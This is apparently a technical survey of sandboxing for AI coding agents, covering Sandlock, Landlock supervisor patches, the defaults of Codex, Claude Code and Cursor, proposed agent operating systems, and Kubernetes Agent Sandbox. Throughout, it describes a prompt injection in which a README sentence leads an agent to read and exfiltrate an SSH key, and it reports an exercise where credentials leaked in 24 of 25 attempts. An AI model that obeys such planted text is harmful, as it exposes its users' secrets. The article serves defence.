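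For a connection to a particular host, Sandlock's supervisor reads the address once, checks its own copy and connects using a duplicate of the command's socket. Sandlock looks up each permitted host name when the sandbox starts and keeps the result, so a later change to the name's address can't redirect the connection to a different machine. A local proxy can also check the method, host and path of web requests. It can check encrypted requests only if the command trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies. Otherwise, Sandlock checks only the destination.

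When a command starts another program, the supervisor has to let the original call continue. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could alter the call's arguments, and denies the call if it cannot freeze them. The application running the agent can also tighten the policy at this point. For example, it can withdraw network access when the test program starts, because installing packages needs the network but running tests usually doesn't. Landlock alone cannot apply a policy change made from outside the process, a limit that some developers want to remove. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal, because hostile code can rename its tools, so the protection comes from withdrawing the access.

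Sandlock can also make file changes reversible. The supervisor redirects a command's writes to a separate directory, and when the command reads a file, it gets the changed version if one exists and the original otherwise. When the command ends, the user can merge the changes into the original directory, discard them or keep them for inspection. This would help if an agent deleted the wrong files, but not with the upload, because Sandlock cannot take back data that has left the machine. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the results, but they have not built this.

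They address prompt injection by splitting a task into stages with different permissions, connected by pipes. One stage might read private data but have no network access, while another has network access but receives only what comes through the pipe. An attacker who hijacks one stage gets only that stage's permissions. That stage can still put misleading or private data into the pipe, and the agent's developer has to find a sensible way to divide the task. This would be difficult in the README example, where the agent needs to read the project's instructions, change its code and probably download packages.

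The measurements come from one modest computer (a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U with 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18). Wang and Zheng measured start-up time by running a trivial command 20 times after a warm-up and taking the median. The command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, including about 5 that Sandlock added, and roughly 44 times as long in Docker. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a user would notice Docker's delay but not Sandlock's.

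They also tested Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients, and took the median of five runs. The differences from running without a sandbox were within measurement noise:

| Redis measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

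Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed throughput.

The Redis result is convincing for the fixed rules but is weak evidence about the supervisor, because the kernel handled nearly all the work in this test without it. In a separate test, the supervisor checked every message between two sandboxed programs, and the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The increase is negligible next to a language model call, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Reversible writes could add more delay during a large build, since by default the supervisor takes part in each file operation, but Wang and Zheng did not time such a build.

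Sandlock passed all ten of the authors' checks on whether it enforced its policies. The checks covered simple cases, such as reading outside a permitted directory or exceeding a memory limit, and did not include deliberate attempts to escape. Python, `make`, Node and `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, but the authors leave a systematic compatibility study for later.

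According to Wang and Zheng, Sandlock depends on the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's runtime being sound, and it does not protect against kernel flaws, side channels or deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. Its memory limit counts the address space a program requests, which suits buggy code better than hostile code. Control groups limit memory more strongly. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when mutually hostile users share a machine.

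### What coding agents use by default

The main coding agents use similar mechanisms. OpenAI's Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, the built-in macOS sandbox, and under bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Bubblewrap (`bwrap`) is a small tool that uses namespaces to give a command its own view of the files and network. Anthropic's Claude Code also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses Seatbelt on macOS, but on Linux it prefers Landlock and falls back to bubblewrap, according to Cursor's *Terminal*.

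Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex's Linux sandbox previously used Landlock too, combining it for files with seccomp for the network. Codex probably switched to bubblewrap partly because it can protect a folder inside a writable one, which Landlock's rules cannot easily express. Codex now keeps a project's `.git` directory read-only while the rest of the project stays writable.

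Codex and Cursor turn their sandboxes on by default. Claude Code's sandbox appears to be optional, since Anthropic tells users to run a `/sandbox` command and choose a mode. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, users had to start Claude Code with a special flag, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts*.

These defaults are looser than the example policy because they mostly restrict writes and network access. Cursor's sandboxed commands can read the whole filesystem, and Claude Code's sandbox also allows reads. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, users can configure its sandbox to block reads of particular files. A sandboxed command in any of the three could therefore probably print the SSH key. With the network off, the command could not send the key anywhere itself, but the runtime would still pass the command's output to the model's provider.

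Developers should not rely on the model to refuse malicious prompts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak.

Cursor says it blocks network access by default, but its default setting lets sandboxed commands reach a built-in list of domains, including package registries and cloud providers. Commands on a user's allowlist skip the sandbox, and when a command fails inside the sandbox, Cursor offers to add it to that list. Accepting this offer for a general-purpose tool such as `python` removes most of the sandbox's protection.

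A sandbox around commands also doesn't cover everything an agent does. In Claude Code, the built-in file tools, tool servers and hooks (scripts that run at set points) stay outside it. Anthropic publishes a separate package that confines the entire process. Similarly, the sandbox for the Zed editor's agent covers only the terminal and the web-fetching tool, and permission settings control the other tools.

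Agents respond differently when a Linux system lacks a feature they need. According to its May 2026 documentation, Cursor requires kernel 6.2 or later with Landlock version 3, as well as user namespaces, which let an ordinary user act as root inside a restricted environment. If the kernel does not meet these requirements, Cursor asks for approval before it runs commands. Codex uses an installed copy of bubblewrap if it finds one and otherwise a bundled copy, which needs user namespaces. It shows a warning at start-up if bubblewrap is missing or the bundled copy cannot create the namespace. Codex's sandbox may not work inside Docker, in which case OpenAI advises users to configure the container to provide the isolation and run Codex there with its own sandbox off.

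Some Linux distributions deliberately restrict user namespaces. Salaün notes that creating one requires no privilege but grants every administrative capability within it, which exposes more of the kernel to attack. OpenAI's documentation gives a command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine, so a developer who runs it to confine one program weakens a protection against every program. Cursor's desktop package instead includes an AppArmor profile for its own sandbox, which is the better solution.

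Landlock's documentation recommends dropping restrictions that the kernel doesn't support. This is reasonable for a document viewer, where partial protection is better than none. On a kernel with Landlock version 3, the example policy would still protect the SSH key, but the port rule would be dropped, so commands could connect anywhere. That is dangerous if the developer has stopped reviewing commands because there is a sandbox. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock instead requires Landlock version 6, which arrived in Linux 6.12, and won't run on anything older.

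Cursor's fallback of asking the user is probably a weak compromise. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Anthropic's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, so a developer whose kernel cannot support a sandbox may face several times as many.

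## Proposals for new kernel interfaces and the case against them

A Landlock policy or a container's settings must be set before a command starts. If the command then needs another directory, the kernel denies access, and someone has to loosen the restrictions and rerun it. Since March 2025, Tingmao Wang, a Microsoft engineer who contributes to Landlock outside work, has been trying to add a way for users to grant a sandboxed program more access while it waits. Some researchers want operating systems to go much further and check whether an agent's action fits its task. Other developers argue that agents need no new kernel features.

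### Asking for permission while a program waits

Wang (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 0/9] Landlock supervise*, demonstrated the idea with a sandboxed shell. When the command `ls` tried to list the root directory, a supervisor program showed the command's name and the path, and offered the choices "yes", "always" and "no". The user agreed, and the listing appeared. When the user then refused an attempt to add a line to a system-wide settings file, the shell reported an error.

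Wang proposed the feature so that Firejail, a sandbox for desktop programs, could ask about extra files without restarting the program. Wang also wanted a protected mode for code editors and terminals, because attackers had been tricking developers into building projects that steal secrets. By February 2026 the list of uses also included tracking which files a build depends on, but it still did not include agents. A coding agent could use the feature too, and the README example is close to the attack Wang had in mind.

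Salaün (2025), replying to *[RFC PATCH 0/9] Landlock supervise* as Landlock's maintainer, called the idea "very promising". It was not entirely new. TOMOYO, another LSM, already had a way to prompt for permission, and Ubuntu had built something similar around AppArmor, as Wang (2026) acknowledged in the same thread. Wang and Salaün agreed to split the work into three stages, which Wang (2026) describes in *[RFC] Landlock*, a request for comments sent to the kernel's security mailing list:

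- A "quiet flag" lets a sandbox suppress log entries for denials it expects. It is useful by itself, and could later control which denials reach the supervisor.
- "Mutable domains" let a supervisor change the rules for a program that is already running under them.
- Supervisor notification tells the supervisor when Landlock has denied something, so that it can decide whether to change the rules.

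In Wang's design, the supervisor permits an access by adding a rule instead of just answering yes or no. One reason is speed. If a user approves a folder with thousands of files, one rule covers them all, whereas individual answers would wake the supervisor for every file. The other reason is how the kernel handles locks. When a program creates or renames a file, the kernel consults Landlock while holding a lock on the directory, and waiting there for a person to answer could hang other programs that use the same directory. The check therefore returns immediately, and the program waits at a safer point. By then, a "yes" can't change the result of the check, and honouring it anyway could open a race in which the path now refers to a different file. Once the supervisor has added a rule, the request has to pass under the new rules.

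The changeable rules would work like this:

1. The supervisor creates a ruleset that only it can edit. From this it obtains a second, linked ruleset for the program it wants to confine.

2. The program applies the linked ruleset to itself, as with ordinary Landlock. The rules in it are fixed.

3. When the program requests access, the kernel looks at the fixed rules first, which is quick. If they don't allow the request, the kernel looks at the supervisor's rules, and either set can permit it. A program under several layers of restrictions needs permission from every layer.

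4. The supervisor edits its own ruleset at any time, but the edits have no effect until it commits them. The kernel then builds a new ruleset and switches to it in a single step.

The single step matters because Landlock checks a path from the file upward, one directory at a time. Suppose a supervisor narrows a program's access from `/a` to `/a/b` just as the program opens a file in `/a/b`. If the rule moved after the kernel had checked `/a/b` and found no rule there, the kernel would continue to `/a`, find no rule there either, and deny access to a file that both the old and new policies allow. To prevent this, the kernel would record which ruleset is current at the start of each check and use it until the check ends. With 16 layers, this takes 128 bytes of the kernel's stack, a small area of working memory, and Wang asked reviewers for ways to reduce it.

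Other parts of the design were also unsettled, including when to check whether a program may truncate a file (cut it short). Landlock currently decides this when the program opens the file. If the rules can change after that, the kernel could keep the original decision, which requires the supervisor to foresee the need to truncate, or it could check again at the time of truncation, which is slower. Wang leaned towards checking again. Prototype code existed for both remaining stages, but Wang described it as "largely generated, somewhat buggy, and unreviewed".

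Justin Suess, another Landlock contributor, first addressed how a supervisor would take access away. Salaün had suggested a flag that would reduce an existing rule to the rights it shared with a new one. Suess (2026), in *[RFC] Landlock*, found it confusing that a function named `landlock_add_rule` would sometimes remove access. Suess preferred to keep rulesets unchangeable, let programs combine two of them into a third, and swap in that new ruleset as a whole. This is cleaner, but a supervisor would have to build an entire ruleset to change one rule.

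A harder problem is keeping the supervisor separate from the program it supervises. Ordinary Landlock guarantees that nothing can lift a restriction once a process has applied it. With a supervisor, that guarantee holds only if the confined program cannot access the supervisor's ruleset. Wang wants the kernel to stop programs from supervising themselves, partly because such a program could wait forever for its own answer. Suess pointed out that self-supervision is hard to detect, since processes can pass rulesets to each other, and a careless developer could apply a policy to every thread in a process, including the supervisor's. Suess suggested tying each ruleset to the restrictions in force where a program first uses it, but conceded that this would not prevent deadlocks caused by other security modules that also wait for answers.

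### Three candidate interfaces

The last stage needs a way to carry the supervisor's messages. Wang proposed three, and Suess examined each the next day.

Salaün had suggested reusing fanotify, a Linux facility that informs a program about activity on files and can hold up an access until the program replies. Suess's most serious objection is that holding up accesses through fanotify currently requires administrator privileges, while Landlock is meant to be usable without them. Fanotify's events also centre on an open file, and Landlock covers things that don't involve one, such as TCP ports and signals. Fanotify has no permission events for many of the actions Landlock controls, including deleting and renaming files. Developers could add support for all of this because the format is extensible, but network decisions would look out of place in an interface for watching files.

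Seccomp notification already lets a supervisor hold a system call, but Suess thought it a worse fit than fanotify. Its messages contain the call's number and up to six arguments, which may not fully describe the access that Landlock denied. Where an argument points to a file name in memory, the supervisor would have to read that memory and face the familiar race condition. It would also have to interpret call numbers differently on each processor architecture. Wang also had doubts because seccomp sends its messages before a call runs, whereas Landlock denies access partway through.

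Suess therefore favoured a dedicated interface that reuses some of fanotify's internal code. Designing one still would not be easy. Wang's first draft could include only one destination name, so it described renaming badly, and Suess asked whether the kernel may delay a network connection when the program has asked not to wait. Kernel developers could also never remove a dedicated interface once they had added it.

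Only the quiet flag has reached users of the main kernel. Torvalds merged it on June 19, 2026, along with the UDP rules, as part of the Linux 7.2 changes that Salaün (2026) listed in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*. The August changes for Linux 7.3, which Salaün (2026) listed in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, let monitoring tools observe Landlock's decisions in much more detail but include neither mutable domains nor supervisor notification. In the abstract of a talk for October's Linux Security Summit Europe, Wang (2026) still described the supervisor as a proposal.

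The talk also covered libturnstile, Wang's library for interactive sandboxing on existing kernels. It uses seccomp notification and bind mounts, which make an existing file or directory appear at a second place in the file tree. In 2025 Wang had expected a correct seccomp-based solution to be extremely complex and slow. The library shows that an ordinary program can at least provide interactive sandboxing, so the argument for the Landlock version now depends more on speed and simplicity than on necessity.

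### Operating systems for agents

Wang's supervisor would forward questions about files or ports in the same way for agents as for any other program. Three research papers from 2026 argue that files and ports are the wrong level of detail, because a file permission cannot express why an agent is requesting the file.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that the missing guarantee is mandatory checking that an agent cannot bypass. They say most existing safeguards for agents are optional add-ons that run in the same process as the agent. Such a safeguard may inspect the parameters of a tool call but miss what the tool's child processes do. In their example, an agent reviewing a proposed code change reads a comment planted by an attacker and saves a summary in its memory. A second agent later trusts the summary and deploys malicious code, although no step breaks a rule about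 system calls. They compare such rules to a packet filter, which can block a network port but can't recognise a malicious database command inside a web request.

AgentKernel would check four things: who authorised the agent, what text enters the model's context, where each item in its memory came from, and whether a tool's actual behaviour matches its permissions. Despite the name, it is a layer above the Unix kernel, which would still manage files and devices. For the last check, AgentKernel would attach eBPF programs to the kernel and monitor the agent's child processes. Zou and colleagues claim that the boundary is "non-bypassable by construction", but the contributions they list are a diagnosis, a design, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, so the claim is about a design and isn't backed by attacks on a running system. Even a check that can't be bypassed can be inaccurate,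 and AgentKernel's input filter would still have to tell a README's legitimate instructions from planted ones.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical design. Its authors, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, observe that users authorise tasks while operating systems grant access to resources. A user who asks for a summary of experimental results in effect gives the agent general abilities to read files, open connections and start programs, which an attacker can combine to do something the user never authorised. They want to guarantee that even a fully compromised agent cannot have an effect outside its declared task.

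AgenticOS would take ordinary system calls away from the agent. Before the agent starts, it submits a manifest listing its inputs, output targets, network domains and tools, and the system generates an interface containing only what the manifest declares. The agent has no function for opening a connection unless it has declared network access. If it has, it may get a function such as `FetchJSON` or `UploadArtifact`, and a gateway outside its environment handles the connection and keeps the passwords. A minimal new kernel underneath only isolates agents, schedules them and attests to what they are running. AgenticOS would change far more than AgentKernel, and it too is only a design. Zhao and colleagues say they do not elaborate on a particular implementation.

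The central difficulty for AgenticOS is keeping its new interface narrow. The paper acknowledges that the allowed operations must not add up to another general system-call table. This seems feasible for an agent that books meeting rooms, but it is harder for a coding agent, because running a project's tests means running whatever code the project contains. AgenticOS would provide compiling and testing as system tools, but it would still have to confine an arbitrary program by some other means, most obviously containers or virtual machines.

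In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) of IBM compare today's competing agent frameworks to the many incompatible versions of Unix before POSIX, the standard that let programs move between them. For each established abstraction, such as the process or the file, they ask what it guaranteed, whether the guarantee holds for agents, and what would have to change. They arrive at thirteen primitives for an agent platform.

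Two of the gaps Steinder and Franke find bear directly on access control. First, agents discover what they need as they go, so nobody can declare their permissions at deployment. Second, no existing operating system distinguishes actions that can be undone from those that can't, or requires more authority for those that can't. It either permits or forbids an action, whether the action is deleting a temporary file or sending an email. Steinder and Franke share Sharma and Shah's overly strong claim that older systems assumed deterministic programs, but the two gaps don't depend on it.

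Unlike the other two proposals, this one partly exists. Steinder and Franke describe open-source projects, including rossoctl, that prototype some of the primitives. The prototypes run on existing cloud software without replacing the kernel, which they present as evidence that no replacement is needed. Although their paper calls for a new kind of operating system, this conclusion puts them closer to the sceptics than the title suggests.

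### The case for ordinary security

Colin Walters, a long-time developer of Linux system and container software, makes the sceptical case most directly in *Agent security is just security* (2026). He was responding to sudden enthusiasm for Landlock among people building agents, and in particular to nono, a Landlock-based sandbox. Nono's developer had written that agents get access to SSH keys and browser cookies because nobody had built the tools to say "you can have this, but not that".

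Walters replies that such tools have existed for well over a decade. A Docker container starts with none of the user's files, and the user can share one directory or a single read-only credentials file with it by adding one command-line option. Flatpak has isolated desktop programs in a similar way for about as long, and container tools can run their containers inside virtual machines for stronger separation. Developers have spent years finding mistakes in this software. Walters argues that an agent that runs arbitrary code needs the same treatment as anything else that does, because "agentic AI is just another workload from the perspective of kernel/host level isolation".

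On this view, the README attack succeeded because someone gave an agent access to a whole user account. A container holding only the project would have kept the SSH key out of reach, without new kernel code or any need to work out the agent's intentions. Walters warns against letting an agent read everything, since an attacker can steal browser cookies as well as keys. The default settings of Cursor and Claude Code allow broad reads, so their users lack protection that the kernel has offered for years. New interfaces wouldn't fix that, because vendors could leave better restrictions loose too.

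Walters does not oppose Landlock but thinks it works best inside a container, where a program can use it to restrict its own children further. Landlock's developers accept at least part of this. When asked whether Landlock could isolate files as thoroughly as the namespaces that containers use, Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/5] landlock* answered that it would first need control over how programs walk through directories. Walters also reports finding flaws in two other new sandboxes for agents within two weeks. One of them used bubblewrap but isolated too little. This evidence is anecdotal, but it supports the worry that people who build new tools repeat old mistakes.

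Walters names two limits to the argument. Some programs, such as code editors, are most convenient with access to all of a user's data. Handling credentials also probably requires new tools. A typical server program gets a few fixed passwords and is hard to trick into revealing them. An agent's needs change as it works, and a planted sentence may be enough to make it reveal its credentials.

The post also conflicts less with Wang's proposal than its title implies. Walters praises Flatpak's portals, which let an isolated program obtain a file when the user picks it in a dialog. Wang had looked at the same mechanism in 2025 and found that it needs close cooperation from the program. Unlike a word processor, which can open a dialog, a compiler just tries to open a path. Applying Flatpak's approach to a program that doesn't cooperate requires administrator privileges. This gap in the existing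 tools would exist even without language models.

### Misbehaving by design

Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel maintainer, takes a position between these camps. In June 2026 he announced a sandbox for agents' tools that uses Landlock on Linux and the built-in equivalents on macOS and Windows. He considers it easier to deploy than a bubblewrap container and more tolerant of failures (Sakkinen, 2026, *Landstrip*).

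Discussing a later version on a social network for kernel developers, Sakkinen told James Morris, a longtime maintainer of the kernel's security code, that coding agents are "bad behaving processes by design". He meant that they need a sandbox to keep them from going too far, which is a different problem from stopping someone who is actively trying to break into the system. Landstrip is meant for the first, milder problem. Morris had apparently endorsed the tool, but his visible reply was a joke about programming for Windows in the 1990s, so it's unclear from the exchange whether he agrees with Sakkinen about agents.

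The distinction affects how much isolation is enough. An agent that deletes the wrong directory while tidying up will usually stop at an error message, but one that follows an attacker's instructions may look for a way around it. Sakkinen writes that treating the agent as an adversary requires much tighter security, because the agent reacts so quickly that the sandbox must have no race conditions. For hosting coding agents, he recommends a fine-grained sandbox to protect the home directory, inside a container whose system files the user can throw away. Both tools already exist, which supports Walters's position, although Walters would start with the container.

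### A file nobody listed

The positions differ more clearly on a task whose files nobody can list beforehand. Suppose the developer asks an agent why a project builds on a colleague's computer but not on their own. The agent reads the project and finds that the build uses a library in a neighbouring folder. It then needs the package manager's settings file, which is in the home directory and also contains a token for the company's private package server. Along the way, it comes across the planted sentence and tries to read the SSH key.

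If fixed rules cover only the project, the agent cannot reach the library, the settings file or the key, so the key is safe but the agent is stuck. The developer can add the neighbouring folder, which for a container normally means starting a new one, or open up the whole home directory and lose the protection, since Landlock cannot exclude one folder from a permitted tree. Landstrip works around this by scanning the tree at the start and permitting everything except the forbidden parts. According to Sakkinen, changes made outside the sandbox after the scan have no effect on the policy, which he regards as a security benefit. However, if the colleague's fix arrives as a new file after the scan, the agent may be unable to read it.

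Run-time approval suits this case better. Under Wang's design, the kernel would hold the compiler's request for the library until the developer approved the folder, and the build would then continue. The developer would next see a request for the settings file and would probably allow it, which would also expose the token because a file permission covers the whole file. The last request would be for the SSH key, and an attentive developer would refuse it.

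Coding agents can get much of this without a new interface, because most of their commands are short. Sakkinen's plug-in for the Pi coding agent computes a new policy for each command, so it can ask the user and apply the answer to the next one. In *Self-sandboxing apps*, a thread on a programming-language forum, a developer describes an agent that reruns a blocked tool if the user agrees. Kernel support would matter more for a build that fails after forty minutes, or a script that has changed half a database and can't safely start over. The strongest case for Wang's proposal is therefore long-running programs, as it was with Firejail.

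Approval also depends on how carefully the approver reviews each request. Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt, according to *LinkedIn Announcement* (slavadubrov, 2026), which calls prompts approved at that rate "telemetry" rather than a security control. The post reports that Anthropic responded with a two-stage classifier that skips the prompt for low-risk actions and stops the agent after repeated refusals. A supervisor could put the same kind of classifier behind Wang's interface, since the kernel accepts the rule from either a person or a program.

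That would be a check on meaning, which in principle is what the task needs, because the library is relevant to a failed build and the key seems not to be. Some builds, though, download private code over SSH and need the key. A classifier with information about the project might recognise this, but a planted sentence might also lead it to conclude wrongly that a build needs the key.

Some of the research proposals handle this case better than others. AgenticOS requires the agent to declare its files before it starts, so an unforeseen file is as unavailable as under fixed rules unless someone approves a new manifest. Steinder and Franke's distinction between reversible and irreversible actions would help if the platform applied it when the agent sends the key out, which cannot be undone. Reading the key changes nothing on the machine. AgentKernel's labels could in principle allow the read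 and block the sending, but once a secret and a public file are in the same context, it is hard to tell which of them shaped the next output. A cautious system would treat the whole output as secret and block the developer's legitimate uploads too.

Walters's approach avoids having to judge individual reads by keeping anything worth stealing out of the agent's working environment. The developer copies the library and the settings file, without its token, into a container where the agent may read any file. This takes some effort and assumes that the fault will still appear in the container, which is doubtful when the agent is diagnosing a problem with a particular machine. The build may also still have to log in to the package server. A service outside the container could log in for it without handing over the token, much as AgenticOS's gateway would. An agent that followed the planted sentence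 then couldn't steal the token, but it could still ask the service for packages that the developer never wanted.

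## Running agents in Kubernetes containers

A developer can prepare a container for one agent by hand, as Walters suggests. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers has to automate this. Many such companies already use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. In November 2025 Google introduced Agent Sandbox, an addition to Kubernetes that gives each agent its own environment. Google now develops it with others in the Kubernetes community.

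### Why agents needed a new object

Kubernetes users usually start containers by submitting an object, a written description of what should be running. A program called a controller compares the description with the cluster and corrects any difference. The smallest thing Kubernetes runs is a pod, which is one or more containers that share a machine and a network address. Most of the older objects manage groups of pods. A Deployment keeps interchangeable copies of a pod running, which suits a web server because any copy can answer any request. A StatefulSet gives each copy a number and its own storage, which suits a database spread over several machines.

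Agents fit neither pattern well. On the Kubernetes blog, Janet Kuo and Justin Santa Barbara explain why SIG Apps, the group responsible for running applications on Kubernetes, wanted something new. An agent is a single workload that keeps state, runs for a long time and often executes untrusted code. One copy can't replace another, because each holds a different user's files and half-finished work. Most agents are also idle for hours between short bursts, so a company would like to pause them and resume them quickly.

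Administrators could already approximate this by combining three objects for each agent: a StatefulSet with one copy, a Service to give it a network name, and a claim on disk space. That is tolerable for one agent, but Kuo and Santa Barbara call it an "operational nightmare" for thousands, since somebody has to create, track and delete every set.

Little of this is specific to AI. Kubernetes' *Overview* of the project lists other uses, including research notebooks, development environments and small databases. Walters's claim that agents are just another workload therefore holds up fairly well here. SIG Apps decided the workload needed a new object, though it defined that object by how the workload behaves rather than by the language model inside it.

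The decision also required less commitment than a new system call would. Kubernetes lets a project add a new type of object to a running cluster without changing Kubernetes itself. Agent Sandbox's developers could therefore publish early versions and break compatibility between them, which Landlock's developers cannot do.

### The parts of Agent Sandbox

The central object is the Sandbox, which describes one pod with a lasting name and, optionally, its own disks. Kubernetes' *Runtime API* sets out how a Sandbox behaves during its lifecycle.

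A sandbox keeps its name when Kubernetes replaces its pod, but the pod's network address can change. Kubernetes may later give the old address to a different pod, so a client that saved the address could connect to someone else's sandbox. Looking the sandbox up by name is safer, but requires a Service. Early versions created a Service for every sandbox. Version 0.4.6 made this optional because the extra network bookkeeping slowed down clusters with thousands of pods.

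To pause a sandbox, a user sets its mode to "Suspended". The controller then shuts down the pod but keeps the Sandbox object and its disks. When the sandbox resumes, the controller creates a new pod from the current description and reattaches the disks. Files survive, but the contents of memory and any running programs, such as a long build, are lost. Kuo and Santa Barbara write that sandboxes can resume "exactly where they left off", which is true only of an agent that saves its progress to disk. Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE, can also take snapshots of pods and restore idle agents from them.

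It is less clear whether a paused sandbox resumes automatically. Kubernetes' *Documentation* describes resumption on an incoming connection as built in, but the overview lists it as one of the developers' goals. The reference describes only the manual mode setting.

A sandbox can also have a shutdown time, when the controller deletes its pod and any Service. By default, the Sandbox object remains, as do its disks and whatever the agent saved on them. To delete the data, an administrator must choose the "Delete" policy or remove the object later.

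Three more objects help manage sandboxes in bulk. A SandboxTemplate is a reusable description of a sandbox, a SandboxWarmPool keeps sandboxes started and waiting, and a SandboxClaim is a request for one of them. Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart* assigns the template to an administrator and the claim to a user, so the user doesn't need to know about runtimes or network rules.

Templates also set two security defaults. Pods normally receive a token for contacting the Kubernetes control plane, the servers that store the objects and run the controllers. A template withholds this token unless the administrator asks for it. It also creates network rules that let only the project's router, which forwards client requests, open connections to the sandbox. Under these rules, the sandbox can contact the public internet but not the company's internal addresses or the cloud's metadata server, which can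 hand out a machine's credentials.

These protections do not apply to a Sandbox that a developer creates without a template. Its pod gets Kubernetes' default settings, so it normally receives the token and can contact other pods.

### From claim to running sandbox

Suppose a company offers the coding agent from the README example as an online service. A request would go through these steps:

1. The administrator writes a template with the agent's tools, a disk and a runtime that isolates untrusted code. A warm pool refers to the template and asks for ten sandboxes.

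2. The pool's controller creates ten Sandbox objects, and the Sandbox controller creates a pod for each. The pods start and wait. None of them has a user yet.

3. The developer asks the agent to get the project's tests running. A dispatcher, which is a program outside the sandboxes, creates a claim that names the pool.

4. The claim's controller chooses a waiting sandbox and transfers its ownership from the pool to the claim. This is quick because the pod is already running. The pool is now one short, so its controller starts a replacement.

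5. The controller records the sandbox's name and address in the claim. The dispatcher uses them to tell the pod which session it is serving. An example from Kubernetes connects Anthropic's Claude in this way, with a short loop that polls for work, claims a sandbox and posts the session's details to the pod.

6. The agent copies in the project and starts work. When the claim expires, the controller deletes the sandbox.

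The fast route works only if the waiting sandbox matches the claim. A claim can specify its own disk or environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), but the controller can't add these to a pod that is already running, so it has to start a new one. Templates reject such claims by default.

Waiting sandboxes can also become outdated. If the administrator updates the template with a patched version of a tool, the pool by default keeps its old sandboxes until users claim them, so the next few users get the unpatched tool. A setting called "Recreate" replaces the unclaimed sandboxes immediately. Neither option changes a sandbox already in use. A change to the network rules, however, reaches every sandbox made from the template, because they all share one set of rules.

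### What a warm pool costs

Kuo and Santa Barbara say starting a pod takes about a second, which they consider too long when a user is waiting for an agent to respond. A warm pool removes most of the delay, but the company pays for idle sandboxes.

The following numbers are invented to show the trade-off between cost and waiting time. A new sandbox takes 5 seconds to start, while one already waiting in the pool takes 0.2 seconds to claim. Each waiting sandbox costs 2 cents an hour. Twenty users arrive at once, and those who find the pool empty have to wait for a new sandbox to start.

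| Sandboxes in the pool | Idle cost per day | Average wait for the 20 users |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $0.00 | 5.0 s |
| 10 | $4.80 | 2.6 s |
| 20 | $9.60 | 0.2 s |
| 40 | $19.20 | 0.2 s |

The second ten sandboxes cost as much as the first ten but help only when more than ten users arrive within a few seconds. If that happens once a day, the company pays $4.80 to save ten people 4.8 seconds each. The money spent on the last twenty sandboxes is wasted.

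Steady traffic also needs a pool. If two users arrive every second and a replacement takes five seconds to start, then on average ten replacements are starting at any moment, so a pool of ten would be empty much of the time even without a burst.

The fastest published figures come from Google. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that GKE can provide 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. The post does not describe the test, so it is hard to know how fast an ordinary cluster would be. Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment* sets looser requirements for passing its own load test, with 90% of claims ready within one second and 99% within five.

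Even a 200-millisecond delay is far longer than Sandlock's. But Sandlock adds its delay to every command, while an agent normally claims a sandbox once and runs many commands in it, so the difference matters less than it seems.

A pool can also run out of sandboxes at these speeds. According to the performance guide, one pool can sustain at most about 70 to 85 new sandboxes per second. If users claimed 300 per second, a pool of 1,000 would be empty in about five seconds. The guide recommends splitting large pools and limiting how fast they refill, because creating many replacements at once leaves the control plane with less capacity to handle users' claims.

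Google Cloud also measured the capacity that idle agents take up, by packing OpenClaw agents onto one machine. With warm pools for sudden spikes, the machine held 133 agents. When Google froze more of the idle agents and accepted start-up times of up to five seconds, the machine held 274, more than three times the baseline. The second arrangement is better for an agent that sorts email overnight.

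Royal and Hockin expect some customers to run tens or hundreds of millions of mostly idle agents, and they say that pausing and resuming so many pushes the limits of the Kubernetes control plane. So six months after introducing an object for each agent, Google was working on another open-source project, Agent Substrate, which moves agents on and off pods that are already running and bypasses part of the control plane.

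### Releases since November 2025

The first version, which Google presented at the KubeCon conference on November 11, 2025, included sandboxes, warm pools, scheduled shutdown and a Python client. Kuo (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Agent Sandbox Subproject & Release v0.1.1*, formally announced the subproject on February 5, 2026. Version 0.1.1 added tracing and fixed the Python client's support for gVisor, one of the isolating runtimes.

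Important protections, including the restrictive network rules, came later. Kuo (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Agent Sandbox updates*, listed those rules among the changes made between February and May 1, by which time the project had reached version 0.4.3. The same releases gave each sandbox made from a template its own persistent storage. Google declared its GKE version generally available on May 20.

Kubernetes later published a trial release of version 0.5.0. According to its notes, the documentation and examples moved to a new version of the objects, labelled `v1beta1`. The project has since passed 1.0, but the objects still have the beta label. On November 20, 2026, Kubernetes released *k8s-agent-sandbox 1.0.12* (2026), the Python client that takes its version number from the project's releases.

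### gVisor and Kata Containers

Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes but relies on a runtime, the software Kubernetes uses to start containers, to isolate them. If the pod's description doesn't name a runtime, the cluster uses its default, which usually starts an ordinary container.

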